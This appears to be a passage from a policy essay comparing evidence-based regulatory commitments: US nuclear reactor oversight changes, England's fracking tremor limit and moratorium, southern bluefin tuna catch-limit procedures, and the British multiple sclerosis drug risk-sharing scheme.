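Since May 2026, no number of White results has been enough to move a plant into Column 3. In 2011, the Perry plant in Ohio entered Column 3 with two Whites in the same area of safety, and the NRC raised the number to three at the end of 2015. Gavrilas supported the 2026 change by noting that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. This is weak evidence, because the NRC had made it harder to do so that same year. Her better argument is that each White represents a low to moderate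 risk and already triggers its own inspection.

She concedes that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 for too long, and suggests that staff could use a departure to increase oversight. A plant with three Whites used to get the more demanding inspection unless the executive director signed a memorandum to prevent it, but now gets that inspection only if the executive director signs a memorandum requiring it.

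A White problem that the owner finds also no longer counts in the matrix, although inspectors still check the repair. The NRC wants owners to look harder for faults before an emergency exposes them. Under the old rule, a White problem led to the same extra inspection whether the owner or an inspector found it, which gave owners a reason not to look. Gavrilas's staff estimated that owners had identified about 20% of recent White findings. They cautioned that the exemption could mask a decline and that owners and inspectors would argue over who had found what.

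The largest change is to routine inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports that the staff's plan would cut inspection time at a typical plant from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, a reduction of 38%. The commissioners approved the plan with some amendments. At least two inspectors will remain based at every site. King argues that inspection hours had fallen by only about 7% since 2000 while safety had improved far more, though he acknowledges that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours are needed. Part of that improvement may be due to the inspections.

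Opponents worry that fewer inspectors will miss more problems. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee as saying, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that political influence on the regulator would put the whole country at risk, and pointed to the lax oversight that preceded Japan's Fukushima disaster. In a history of NRC reform, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

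The order of the staff's work is also open to criticism. In June 2025 Gavrilas planned to develop better indicators first and then reduce inspections in the areas they covered. By February 2026 King's staff had dropped the wholesale revision of the indicators, after companies told them the NRC already had access to enough plant data. They went ahead with the inspection cuts anyway. They also abolished the separate procedure for checking owners' indicator figures and moved parts of it into other inspections, because it had uncovered few errors that affected a plant's column. And they reduced the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

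For about ten years, staff had needed the commissioners' approval for major revisions to the process. Under a January decision recorded in Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they will need only to inform the commissioners once the current review is over. The decision matched the position of the chairman, Ho Nieh, who wrote in his vote that it was time to trust the staff to maintain the process. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) quotes him calling it "a living program". Another commissioner, in a vote sheet published by the NRC, thought it premature to decide some elements before the agency understood their combined effect. Staff will be able to loosen the matrix for every plant by notifying the commissioners, but reducing oversight at a single plant will still take a signed public memorandum.

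The commissioners asked for checks on the cuts. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that staff must assess the combined effect of the changes within two years of finishing the related new regulations. They may also restore inspections if they observe "a significant decline in safety performance". The decision does not specify how large the decline must be or which measure would show it.

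## Fracking in England: an earthquake limit and a conditional ban

Fracking releases gas from shale, a rock too dense for gas to flow through on its own. A company drills into the shale and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open. The pumping sometimes causes earthquakes, and British governments have tried two ways of dealing with them. From 2012 a company had to stop pumping after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. In November 2019 ministers halted all fracking in England until there was "compelling new evidence" about the tremors.

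### How injected water moves a fault

Most of the tremors that fracking causes are far too small to feel. Larger ones can happen when the injected water reaches an existing fault. Rock presses the two sides of a fault together, and friction keeps them from sliding. Water inside the fault pushes the sides apart, which reduces the friction. The fault slips when τ > μ(σ − p), where τ is the stress pushing one side past the other, μ is the friction coefficient, σ is the stress clamping the sides together and p is the water pressure.

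Suppose the stress pushing a fault to slip (τ) is 20 megapascals, the stress clamping it shut (σ) is 60, the water pressure inside it (p) is 25 and the coefficient of friction (μ) is 0.6. Friction can resist up to 0.6 × (60 − 25) = 21 megapascals, so the fault holds. If pumping raises the water pressure by 2 megapascals, friction can resist only 19.8, and the fault slips. Most of the earthquake's energy comes from stress already in the rock, so a company can't work out the earthquake's size just from how hard it pumps.

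In April and May 2011, Cuadrilla caused tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 while fracking England's first shale gas well, Preese Hall, near Blackpool. The government asked three specialists to review the company's studies of the tremors. Green, Styles and Baptie (2012), in *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation*, agreed that the pumping had caused them, but rejected the company's view that more were unlikely. A magnitude 2.3 earthquake needs a slip of only about a centimetre over an area some 100 metres square. Faults of that size are hard to find in advance, and nobody had identified the one that moved.

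### Why 0.5

Cuadrilla's consultants proposed stopping work at magnitude 1.7. They estimated that the smallest tremor that could damage a building was 2.6, and subtracted 0.9 because tremors can grow after pumping ends. Green and colleagues thought 2.6 was a cautious estimate, but they pointed out that a limit of 1.7 would not have stopped work before the magnitude 2.3 tremor in 2011, because the largest earlier tremor was 1.4. They recommended a limit of 0.5, which would make residents less likely to feel tremors and leave a wider margin against damage. They added that the government could adjust the figure with experience.

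A later review by the British Geological Survey (BGS) gives a different reason for the 0.5 limit. According to *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* (Baptie, Segou and colleagues, 2022), the limit was meant to keep the chance of a magnitude 2.5 tremor to about 1%. This is because earthquakes generally become ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so about one in 100 tremors above 0.5 will exceed 2.5. Preese Hall didn't fit this pattern well, because it had unusually few small tremors relative to large ones. If tremors there became only five times rarer with each unit, one in 25 would exceed 2.5, and a limit of 0.5 would give less protection than it seemed to.

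The government adopted the magnitude 0.5 limit in December 2012, when it lifted a temporary halt on fracking that had followed the tremors. Under its "traffic light" rule, a company could pump normally while tremors stayed below magnitude 0 and had to proceed with caution between 0 and 0.5. If a tremor reached 0.5, the company had to stop, reduce the pressure in the well and wait. The wait was 18 hours at the sites Cuadrilla fracked next.

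Britain set its red light lower than any other place with a fracking industry. The limit was magnitude 2.7 in California and 4.0 in Alberta and British Columbia. But Baptie and colleagues note that a British operator could resume after a short pause, whereas a red light elsewhere meant abandoning work in that well. The industry's complaints focused on the low limit.

### Preston New Road

Cuadrilla began fracking again in October 2018 at Preston New Road, a few miles from its first well. The National Audit Office's *Fracking for shale gas in England* (2019) reports six tremors above magnitude 0.5 during that year's fracking, the largest at 1.5 (1.6 in the BGS's later figure). The regulators relied mainly on companies to report on themselves, but the BGS also recorded earthquakes independently, so Cuadrilla had little chance of hiding one.

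Cuadrilla said that, because of the pauses, it had fracked only two of the well's 41 sections as planned. In February 2019 Cuadrilla and another shale company, Ineos, asked for a higher limit, and nearly fifty geoscientists supported a review in a letter to *The Times*. Natascha Engel, the government's shale gas commissioner, resigned that April after six months in the post, complaining that the limit amounted to a ban. In May ministers said they had no plans to review the limit.

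The refusal is reasonable evidence that the trigger was binding, because ministers wanted the industry to grow. In 2016 officials had expected as many as 20 fracked wells, and by 2019 there were three. But public opinion made it easier for ministers to refuse. By March 2019, 40% of people opposed shale gas and 12% supported it.

Cuadrilla started on its next well on 15 August 2019. On 21 August it caused a magnitude 1.6 tremor, paused, and pumped again on 23 August. A tremor of 2.1 followed the next day. On the morning of 26 August, almost 72 hours after the last pumping, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake shook the area, and people felt it several kilometres away. Cuadrilla had described an earthquake of this size as highly unlikely in its plan. At the same distance, a 2.9 moves the ground about 250 times as far as a 0.5. The Oil and Gas Authority (OGA), which regulated the industry, suspended the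 work with seven of 47 planned stages complete.

Cuadrilla could follow the rule and still cause the earthquake because the rule let it resume injecting after a stop. A higher limit with a permanent stop might have worked better. If the rule had required Cuadrilla to abandon the well after any tremor above magnitude 1.5, it would have stopped on 21 August, two days before its last injection, although the fault might have slipped anyway. Research that Baptie and colleagues review suggests setting the red light up to two magnitude units below the earthquake a regulator wants to avoid, since magnitudes can jump suddenly and tremors grew after pumping ended in about a quarter of cases. By that standard, 0.5 was a sensible limit for avoiding a magnitude 2.5 earthquake, provided that the company did not start again.

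### A ban with an undefined condition

The OGA advised ministers that it could not be confident of preventing unacceptable tremors at Preston New Road or anywhere else in England. On 2 November 2019, days after Parliament agreed to an early general election, the government announced a moratorium. Leadsom (2019), the business secretary, told Parliament that the moratorium would last until "compelling new evidence" addressed concerns about predicting and managing the tremors.

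Laid out in the six parts of a commitment to evidence, the two policies look very different.

| Part | Traffic light rule | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Magnitude of each tremor | "Compelling new evidence" |
| Who measures | The company, with the BGS also recording earthquakes | Nobody named |
| Trigger | 0.5 | None stated |
| Response | Stop pumping, reduce the pressure and wait | Ministers end the moratorium, by no stated procedure |
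| Default | Pumping continues | The moratorium continues |
| Override | None for the company | The business secretary still judges each application on its merits |

Ministers also kept changing the wording. The UK government's press release announcing the moratorium, *Government ends support for fracking*, called for evidence that fracking "can be carried out safely here". The Conservative manifesto published later that month required science to show this "categorically". In 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, wanted proof that fracking was "safe, sustainable and of minimal disturbance" to people nearby.

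The same evidence could meet one of these conditions and fail another. A magnitude 2.0 tremor that rattles windows without cracking a wall might be considered safe but still cause more than minimal disturbance. A company might also learn to keep tremors small without being able to predict them, which would satisfy half of Leadsom's condition. No science shows "categorically" that an industrial process is safe, so the manifesto's wording, taken literally, amounted to a permanent ban.

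The OGA came closest to describing the missing evidence. Its director of regulation, Tom Wheeler, said in the same press release that it would need more detailed "geomechanical analysis", the study of stresses in the rock and how faults respond to them. But he did not say what result would be good enough, and ministers did not make the OGA's approval the condition for lifting the moratorium.

The policy also made it harder to collect the evidence it depended on. By 2019 companies had fracked only three English shale wells, all in Lancashire, and the moratorium prevented them from fracking more. Researchers could still study old data and foreign wells, but British geology differs from American geology, and the BGS had too few British cases to compare earthquake rates validly.

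### The review of 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared. In April, Kwarteng asked the BGS whether the science had improved since 2019. The UK government's *Scientific review of shale gas launched* (2022) records Kwarteng's promise that the pause would remain unless the latest evidence met the condition. The BGS was to work from existing research, without drilling or new monitoring. The government also asked whether better modelling meant that ministers "could be completely confident" about predicting tremors, but again did not specify what evidence would be enough to meet the condition.

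Baptie and colleagues found some progress. Machine learning could detect many small tremors that older methods missed, and these sometimes revealed hidden faults. Statistical forecasts tested on the Preston New Road data produced useful estimates of how many tremors to expect. Predicting the largest tremor was harder. When researchers reanalysed data from the second Preston New Road well, one method slightly underestimated the magnitude 2.9 earthquake and another consistently predicted larger tremors than occurred. Even the best surveys could not find every fault capable of a magnitude 3 earthquake. The reviewers concluded that forecasting large earthquakes "remains a scientific challenge".

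The British Geological Survey delivered the review on 5 July, according to its *Scientific report published* (2022). Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September and announced two days later that the moratorium would end. Her government published the review and formally lifted the moratorium on 22 September. The public therefore learned of the decision two weeks before it could read the evidence, which ministers had had since July.

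### The case for lifting the ban, and against

Jacob Rees-Mogg, the new business secretary, set out the government's reasons in the UK Parliament's *Energy Update* (2022). He said the war had made it more important for Britain to produce its own gas, and that "tolerating a higher degree of risk and disturbance" was in the national interest. He accepted that tremors were still difficult to forecast, but argued that geologists needed more test wells to improve their forecasts. UKOOG (2022), the onshore industry's trade association, also took the BGS review as a reason to drill and gather data.

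In the debate recorded in the House of Commons' *Shale Gas Extraction* (2022), Rees-Mogg added that the limit of 0.5 had made fracking almost impossible, while mining and geothermal energy had no such limit. This was a good point, as the BGS found no specific British rules on earthquakes from mining, conventional oil and gas, or geothermal projects. Two geothermal sites in Cornwall do follow vibration limits based on those for blasting and quarrying. The BGS suggested that the government could consider setting consistent targets for every energy industry that might cause earthquakes. Coal mining had caused tremors of up to magnitude 3.1 in Britain, slightly larger than the one that ended fracking.

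Critics in both main parties replied that the government had broken its promise. Ed Miliband, Labour's energy spokesman, said that ministers were changing the safety limits because they lacked the evidence to lift the ban. Greg Knight, a Conservative, objected to taking a risk of unknown size with public safety. Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute, a climate policy centre in London, noted that in 2019 the OGA could not rule out tremors of magnitude 3.5 or more, and that the BGS had since found no conclusive evidence that anyone could. Significant damage to buildings becomes likely at magnitudes between about 3.5 and 4.5, according to research the BGS cites.

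The critics also doubted that fracking would do much for energy supply. Kwarteng had said in April that it would take years to produce commercial quantities of gas and would not affect prices in the near term. Salvador Acha, an engineer at Imperial College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the British Geological Survey's fracking review* that Britain's shale gas potential was low, but that even a small contribution to energy security would help. Reducing imports in the 2030s is a reasonable aim, but it was a weak reason for a government to abandon the condition within weeks of taking office.

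Rees-Mogg gave two defences of the decision that were hard to reconcile. In his written statement he asked people to accept more risk because circumstances had changed, which amounted to an open override for which a named minister was responsible. In the Commons he said that all the evidence already showed fracking to be safe, citing American experience and a British report from 2012. If that was true, he had no need to ask people to accept more risk. The written argument was more candid. The government could have prepared for it in 2019 by stating that an energy emergency might justify an exception and specifying who would have to approve one.

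### Five weeks later

Truss had promised to allow fracking only with local consent, but Rees-Mogg could not explain how anyone would measure it. He suggested that companies win people over with compensation. Mark Menzies, the Conservative MP for the area around Preston New Road, was among those who objected. On 19 October Labour tried to force a debate on a bill to ban fracking. Hansard's *Ban on Fracking for Shale Gas Bill* (2022) records that ministers offered to consult on local consent and seismic limits. Ministers also ordered Conservative MPs to vote with the government. The government won the vote amid chaotic scenes, and Truss resigned the next day.

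Her successor, Rishi Sunak, signalled on his second day in office that the moratorium would return. Shapps (2022), now the business secretary, formally restored it on 27 October in *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration*, again until "compelling new evidence" appeared. He cited the same BGS review that Rees-Mogg had published 35 days earlier. In a letter to MPs, Shapps (2022) wrote that the new administration had also listened to their reports of constituents' views. One company, IGas, hinted at legal action, according to DrillOrDrop's *IGas hints at legal action as government issues new WMS on fracking* (2022).

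The 0.5 earthquake limit held Cuadrilla back for nearly a year, but the moratorium's undefined condition failed to stop the cabinet at its first serious test. This is partly because a regulator could halt Cuadrilla's work, whereas the moratorium was a statement of policy that any later business secretary could replace. A cabinet could have changed a numerical condition too, and Rees-Mogg said he wanted to revisit the 0.5 limit. But a minister who lifts a ban before the evidence meets a published standard has to admit that it falls short. Without a standard, ministers could publish a discouraging review and end the ban on the same day without contradicting any stated test.

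The promise still had some force because every Conservative MP had stood on the manifesto containing it, and opponents quoted it repeatedly. Breaking it was therefore politically damaging for the government. That damage depended on fracking being unpopular, so a similar promise about a popular product would have been easier to break.

The government could have set a better condition by specifying who would judge the evidence and what test it had to pass. For example, it could have promised to reconsider once the BGS certified that a method had forecast the largest tremor to within half a unit of magnitude at 18 of 20 new wells abroad, with every forecast published before pumping began. It would also have had to say how far those results applied to Lancashire. Anyone who promises to resume a paused activity, such as AI development, once it is safe has to settle the same details.

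### From a conditional ban to a permanent one

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a promise to ban fracking permanently. In October 2025 Miliband, by then energy secretary, told the party's conference that the government would legislate for the ban. Reform UK, which was leading the national opinion polls, wanted to allow fracking. By early 2026 no company had fracked an English shale well for more than six years.

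A ban in an Act of Parliament would bind ministers more firmly than the moratorium did, since a new government would have to persuade Parliament to repeal it. But it would also end the promise to follow the evidence, because ministers would not have to reconsider the ban even if geologists learned to forecast these earthquakes reliably.

What any ban covers also depends on how the law defines fracking. Hands (2022), in *Fracking*, confirmed as a minister that the moratorium applied only to operations that need a special consent. The law defines these operations by the volume of fluid injected. In 2025 Europa Oil & Gas was seeking permission for an injection below the volume threshold at Burniston, in North Yorkshire.

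## Southern bluefin tuna: catch limits set by a rule tested in advance

In 2011, the governments that fish for southern bluefin tuna agreed on which data to collect, the formula that would turn the data into a catch limit, and how much the limit could change at one time. Their scientists had already tested the formula on many simulated tuna populations. English ministers, by contrast, never specified what evidence would end their moratorium on fracking.

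Southern bluefin breed in one area, south of Java, and feed across the southern oceans. They take about ten years to mature, so overfishing can continue for years before the breeding stock shows the damage. Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in 1994 to agree on a yearly catch limit. South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, South Africa and the European Union joined later.

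### Years without agreement

The commission decides unanimously, so a single member can block a new limit. In the 1990s the three founding members kept renewing a limit of 11,750 tonnes that dated from 1989, and then failed to agree on any limit. In 1998 Japan began "experimental fishing" beyond its quota, saying this would give a more reliable estimate of how well the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand thought the extra catch could endanger the stock, and in 1999 they took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

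In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), all three countries accepted that the stock was at its lowest level ever, but they disagreed about whether it was recovering and how more fishing would affect it. Japan argued that the dispute was scientific, not legal. The judges said they could not conclusively assess the science but voted 18–4 to hold each country to its last agreed quota while the case continued. A year later an arbitration panel decided it had no jurisdiction and revoked the judges' order, so the countries had to settle the matter themselves.

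The commission began work in 2002 on a management procedure, a set of rules agreed beforehand for adjusting the catch limit as new data arrive (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010, *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*). Its scientists chose one in 2005, and the members accepted it in principle. In 2006, a review of Japanese fish markets indicated that traders had sold far more southern bluefin than fishing fleets had reported catching.

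Nobody knows exactly how much the fleets had hidden. In the main scenario that CCSBT scientists use, longline boats, which trail thousands of baited hooks, caught on average about 1.9 times what they reported between 1989 and 2005, and nearly 2.7 times what they reported in 1994.

The hidden fish also distorted the main measure of the stock, the number of fish that Japanese longliners catch per 1,000 hooks. Concealing catch makes this rate look too low, by an amount that depends on how many of the hidden fish came from reported hooks. The scientists assume that about a quarter did, which raises the 1994 catch rate by about 44%.

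The members shelved the new procedure. *Salvaged pearls* (Kolody and colleagues, 2008) concluded that countries should agree on how to check catches before they design a rule that depends on them. Butterworth's commentary on the paper (2008) disputed some of its other conclusions and defended the approach. Both had a point, since the commission tightened its checks and then tried again to develop a procedure. It cut Japan's quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for 2007. Since 2010, every southern bluefin that members land has needed a numbered tag.

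### Trying out the rule on simulated fish

The scientists disagreed about how many fish there were and how quickly they bred. More argument would not settle this, so they built a set of computer models that covered the plausible answers. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes scenarios that ranged from pessimistic to optimistic.

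To test a candidate rule, the scientists start with one of these simulated stocks and generate the catch rates and survey counts it would produce, with realistic errors. They feed these figures, but not the true number of fish, into the rule. The rule gives a catch limit, the computer removes that many fish, and the remaining fish age and breed until the next decision. The scientists repeat this for decades of simulated time, then start again with another stock. A rule that works only if the stock breeds quickly will do badly in the runs where it breeds slowly.

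The members choose a target, and the scientists tune the rule to meet it. In 2011 the target was a 70% chance of rebuilding the breeding stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. If the stock reached 20% in only 600 of 1,000 simulated futures, the scientists would make the rule more cautious until the stock reached 20% in 700. Australia and Japan could therefore support the same rule without agreeing on which model was right.

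In its 2011 *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure*, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) put the breeding stock at 3–7% of its original size. Its members adopted a rule called the Bali Procedure, which used the longline catch rate and an aerial survey of young fish to set the catch limit for three years at a time. Each change to the limit had to be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes. Hillary and colleagues call the Bali Procedure the first fully tested procedure for an internationally managed tuna stock.

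The members replaced it in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure, partly because they had stopped paying for the aerial survey and partly because they wanted a higher target. CCSBT's *Adoption of a new Management Procedure* (2019) explains that the scientists had tried targets from 25% to 40% of the original stock. Reaching 40% by 2035 would have required substantial cuts in catches. A target of 25% would have allowed much larger catches at first, followed by steep cuts once the stock reached it. The members chose a 50% chance of reaching 30% by 2035, and kept the earlier 70% chance of reaching 20%.

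### From a fish count to a catch limit

The Cape Town Procedure combines three kinds of data. Two of these are the longline catch rate and the number of parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs that scientists find in DNA samples from adults and young fish. The more adults there are in the sea, the fewer of these pairs the samples will contain.

Gene-tagging provides the third. Scientists take a tiny piece of tissue from live two-year-old fish and release them. A year later they sample three-year-olds from the catch and look for the same DNA. In 2017 they tagged 6,480 fish, and the next year they found 67 of them among 11,932 sampled. The estimated number of two-year-olds is 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million.

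The formula multiplies the current limit by a factor for each source. As a simplified example, suppose the limit is 20,000 tonnes and the factors for the catch rate and the family pairs are both 1. The rule takes a five-year average of the gene-tagging counts, giving more weight to years with more matches. An average between 1 million and 2.6 million keeps the limit at 20,000 tonnes. Above 2.6 million, the gene-tagging factor is (average / 2.6 million) to the power 0.25, and below 1 million it is (average / 1 million) to the power 1.5.

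| | Good surveys | Bad surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Average count of two-year-olds | 3.2 million | 0.8 million |
| Multiplier | 1.053 | 0.716 |
| Limit from the formula | 21,070 tonnes | 14,310 tonnes |
| Limit after the 3,000-tonne cap | 21,070 tonnes | 17,000 tonnes |

An average 23% above the upper threshold raises the limit by only 5%, while one 20% below the lower threshold would cut it by 28%. The cap reduces that cut to 15%. If the average stayed at 0.8 million, the limit would drop to 14,000 tonnes at the next decision, three years later. The cap gives fishing companies time to adjust, but it gives the stock less protection when survey results are worst. The simulations included the cap, so the members knew about this drawback when they accepted it.

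The data are also fairly old by the time they affect fishing. Gene-tagging takes about two years to produce an estimate, and the commission normally calculates each limit more than a year before it takes effect. The limit for 2027–2029 is based on data from two-year-olds tagged no later than 2023.

### The exceptional-circumstances clause

The simulations also define when the members can trust the rule. Every year the scientific committee compares the latest results with the range the models predicted. It may declare exceptional circumstances if, for example, a survey result falls outside the middle 95% of the predictions, data are missing, catches exceed the limit, or scientists learn something important about how the fish live.

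The committee then judges how serious the problem is. If the limit may be too high, the rule's figure becomes a maximum and the committee can recommend a percentage cut based on an urgent new stock assessment. If the limit may be too low, the rule's figure can become a minimum. For a milder problem, the committee may recommend only more data or a review. The procedure forbids using the clause for "tinkering" with the limit.

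The commission makes the final decision. Its 2011 resolution lets it depart from the rule only because of information "not otherwise incorporated into the Management Procedure". A member that dislikes the limit therefore can't justify a departure by reinterpreting survey data the rule already uses. Unlike the overrides that economists recommend, a departure carries no penalty. But it needs unanimous support, so any member that prefers the rule's figure can block it.

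| Year | What concerned the scientists | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | An aerial count of young fish at the very bottom of the predicted range | More research, no change to the limit |
| 2019 | An abnormally high catch rate for 2018 | A new statistical method, adopted in 2022 |
| 2020 | No gene-tagging, because of poor fishing and COVID-19 | The rule ran without that year's count |
| 2025 | Cuts to the gene-tagging programme | The largest permitted increase, and a plea to restore the programme |
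| 2026 | A very high catch rate for 2025 | The increase stayed in place |

None of these episodes changed a catch limit. It is reassuring that members have not used the clause to escape the rule, but the last two cases suggest that the committee is more willing to overlook a doubtful measurement when the news is good.

In 2025 the rule recommended raising the limit by 3,000 tonnes, mainly because the catch-rate index for 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969. In *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) give two reasons for distrusting the index. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places and months, so a statistical model has to estimate the catch rate for the rest, and it was predicting high rates in waters where nobody had fished. Boats may also have been keeping more small fish as their quotas grew. The three scientists considered the index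 close to an exceptional circumstance and asked for a further review, but did not recommend a lower limit, because the stock was growing.

Their judgement is defensible. The previous full assessment, in 2023, had put fishing pressure at less than half the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch, so the stock could probably withstand a mistake. The 2026 assessment was also favourable, though it too relied partly on the longline catch rate.

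### The record since 2011

| Years | Yearly limit (tonnes) | How members set it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 11,810 | Negotiation |
| 2010–2011 | 9,449 | Negotiation |
| 2012, 2013, 2014 | 10,449, then 10,949, then 12,449 | Bali Procedure, with the increase phased in |
| 2015–2017 | 14,647 | Bali Procedure |
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 | Bali Procedure |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 | Cape Town Procedure |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | Cape Town Procedure |
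| 2027–2029 | 23,647 | Cape Town Procedure |

The stock has grown along with the limits. CCSBT estimated in 2026 that the stock had reached 28% of its original capacity to reproduce, with a range of 21–37%, up from 23% in 2023. Members heard at that year's meeting, in 2026, that it should reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early.

The commission's summary somewhat overstates the recovery. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* shows the stock rising from about 5% in 2010 to about 20% in 2020, which would be a fourfold increase. But in 2017 the scientists changed how they measure the breeding stock, to give more weight to older fish. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) uses the newer measure for both dates and shows that the stock doubled, from 10% in 2009 to 20% in 2020.

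The rule accounts for only part of the recovery. The stock was at its lowest in 2009, and the members agreed that year to cut the limit by a fifth, two years before they adopted the rule. Ending the hidden catch may have helped as much as that cut. A tuna that hatched in 2012, when the first limit under the rule took effect, would not have bred until about 2022, so the adults that brought the stock back to 20% hatched before 2012.

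Good breeding years probably also explain some of the rise since 2023. CCSBT's *Report of the 24th Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2019) notes that the 2016 aerial survey counted more two-year-olds than any earlier survey. Those fish were reaching maturity by the mid-2020s.

Research on other tuna stocks does not show how much the rule contributed. FiskerForum's *Management measures rebuild tuna stocks* reports that Pons, Branch and colleagues considered catch limits the main reason that overfished tuna stocks had recovered. However, Global Seafood Alliance's *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catch* points out a bias in studies of this kind, because governments tend to impose limits on stocks that are already depleted. In any case, a catch limit can work whether members set it by formula or by negotiation.

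The rule's clearest achievement is that members stopped fighting over the limit and raised it no faster than the data supported. They have used the rule for six three-year periods. It produced an increase in five of them and no change in the other, so it has never required a cut, and nobody knows whether members would accept one of 3,000 tonnes as readily as they accepted the increases.

### Whether members keep to the limits

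Reported catches have stayed below the overall limit in recent years. In 2025 they were 18,891 tonnes, about 9% under it. Since 2018, CCSBT has required members to count every fish they kill against their quotas, including discards and recreational catches. The simulations also allow for some illegal fishing, so a modest amount should not stop the rule from working.

Indonesia's records are the main weakness. The country has been offsetting an earlier overcatch at 91.3 tonnes a year. For 2024 it reported a catch 20 tonnes below its limit, but CCSBT (2025) found that it had sent the data for its small-scale boats very late. About a fifth of its export forms that year also covered more fish than the original catch records showed. Indonesia holds only about 6% of the total quota, so these gaps are much less dangerous than the under-reporting before 2006.

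### Objections to the rule

The rule depends on surveys that members must keep funding, and they have twice cut one. In 2015 they decided to end the aerial survey. This left the Bali Procedure without one of its two inputs, so the scientists had to design another rule. In 2024 members reduced funding for gene-tagging, the aerial survey's replacement. Preece and colleagues warned that the resulting changes amounted to a new, untested procedure. The scientific committee asked the commission to restore the programme so that the commission would not be operating outside its own rule.

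Missing counts also don't lower the catch limit, because the formula gives them a weight of zero and averages the remaining years. This is sensible when a pandemic cancels one survey, but it also lets members save money on surveys without losing any quota. A stricter rule would lower the limit by a set amount for each survey that members chose not to fund.

In response, the commission will hold a review in 2027, in which scientists will compare how cheaper options, such as smaller or less frequent surveys, would affect the results. Simulation suits this well because it can show how much catch the members would have to give up to keep the risk the same with poorer data. But the members should have commissioned that comparison before they cut the funding.

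Another objection is that members can weaken the rule when they choose its target. The 2019 paper on the new procedure listed a low chance of early catch cuts among the qualities members might want, and the scientists dropped the 40% target partly because it required such cuts. The pressure to avoid cuts is real, but it came before anyone knew the later survey results, and the simulations showed what each target would mean for the fish. The target members chose also isn't especially lenient, since at 28% the stock is already about the size that would support the largest sustainable catch.

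## Multiple sclerosis drugs in Britain: price reviews agreed in advance

In 2002 the British health departments and four drug companies agreed on a formula for pricing multiple sclerosis drugs. The National Health Service (NHS) would pay for the drugs immediately and follow about 5,000 patients for ten years. If the patients did worse than a target, prices would fall. The first results were far below the target, but the prices stayed the same.

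Multiple sclerosis damages the brain and spinal cord. Most patients start with relapses, which are attacks followed by some recovery, and many later become steadily more disabled. In trials lasting two or three years, beta interferon and glatiramer acetate reduced relapses by about 30%. The evidence that they slowed disability was weaker, and nobody knew whether any benefit would last.

The National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost, decided that the multiple sclerosis drugs were not. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes considerable opposition from patients' groups, professional bodies and the drug companies. NICE suggested that the health departments look for a cost-effective way to buy the drugs. The government announced its risk-sharing scheme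 on 4 February 2002, the day NICE issued its guidance (Hansard, 2002).

### The terms

NICE compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. It had usually accepted treatments costing up to £30,000 per QALY. The Department of Health's *Cost effective provision of disease modifying therapies for people with multiple sclerosis* (2002) set the limit for this scheme at £36,000, partly because slowing disability might save money on social care. The companies lowered the prices of three of the four drugs at the start. A year's treatment then cost between £5,823 and £8,942.

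Neurologists would score each patient's disability every year on a scale from 0 (no signs of disease) to 10 (death). A patient at 6 needs a stick to walk 100 metres. Analysts would then sort patients into four severity bands and calculate the average loss of quality of life as D(t) = Σ Pᵢ(t)(u₀ − uᵢ), where Pᵢ(t) is the share of patients in band i after t years, and uᵢ and u₀ are the quality of life in band i and in the mildest band.

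They would compare this loss with a forecast for the same patients without treatment, based on about 1,000 people in Ontario whom doctors had followed for an average of 25 years. Suppose the forecast loss by year four was 0.10 and the target with treatment was 0.06, an expected benefit of 0.04. If treated patients lost 0.07, the benefit would be 0.03, a shortfall of 25%.

The scheme tolerated a shortfall of 20% at the first review and 10% at the later ones, which were due every two years. If the shortfall was larger, the price would fall until the drug again cost £36,000 per QALY. In the example, this would normally mean a cut of slightly less than 25%. An adjudication panel with an independent chair would settle the new price. A company that rejected the panel's decision would have to leave the scheme and repay what it owed.

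Cutting a price should have been much easier than withdrawing a drug, because patients would keep their treatment. But the terms gave the companies four weeks to comment on the data and four more to comment on the proposed price, and set no deadline for the analysis. The NHS kept paying the old price if a review came late.

### The first review

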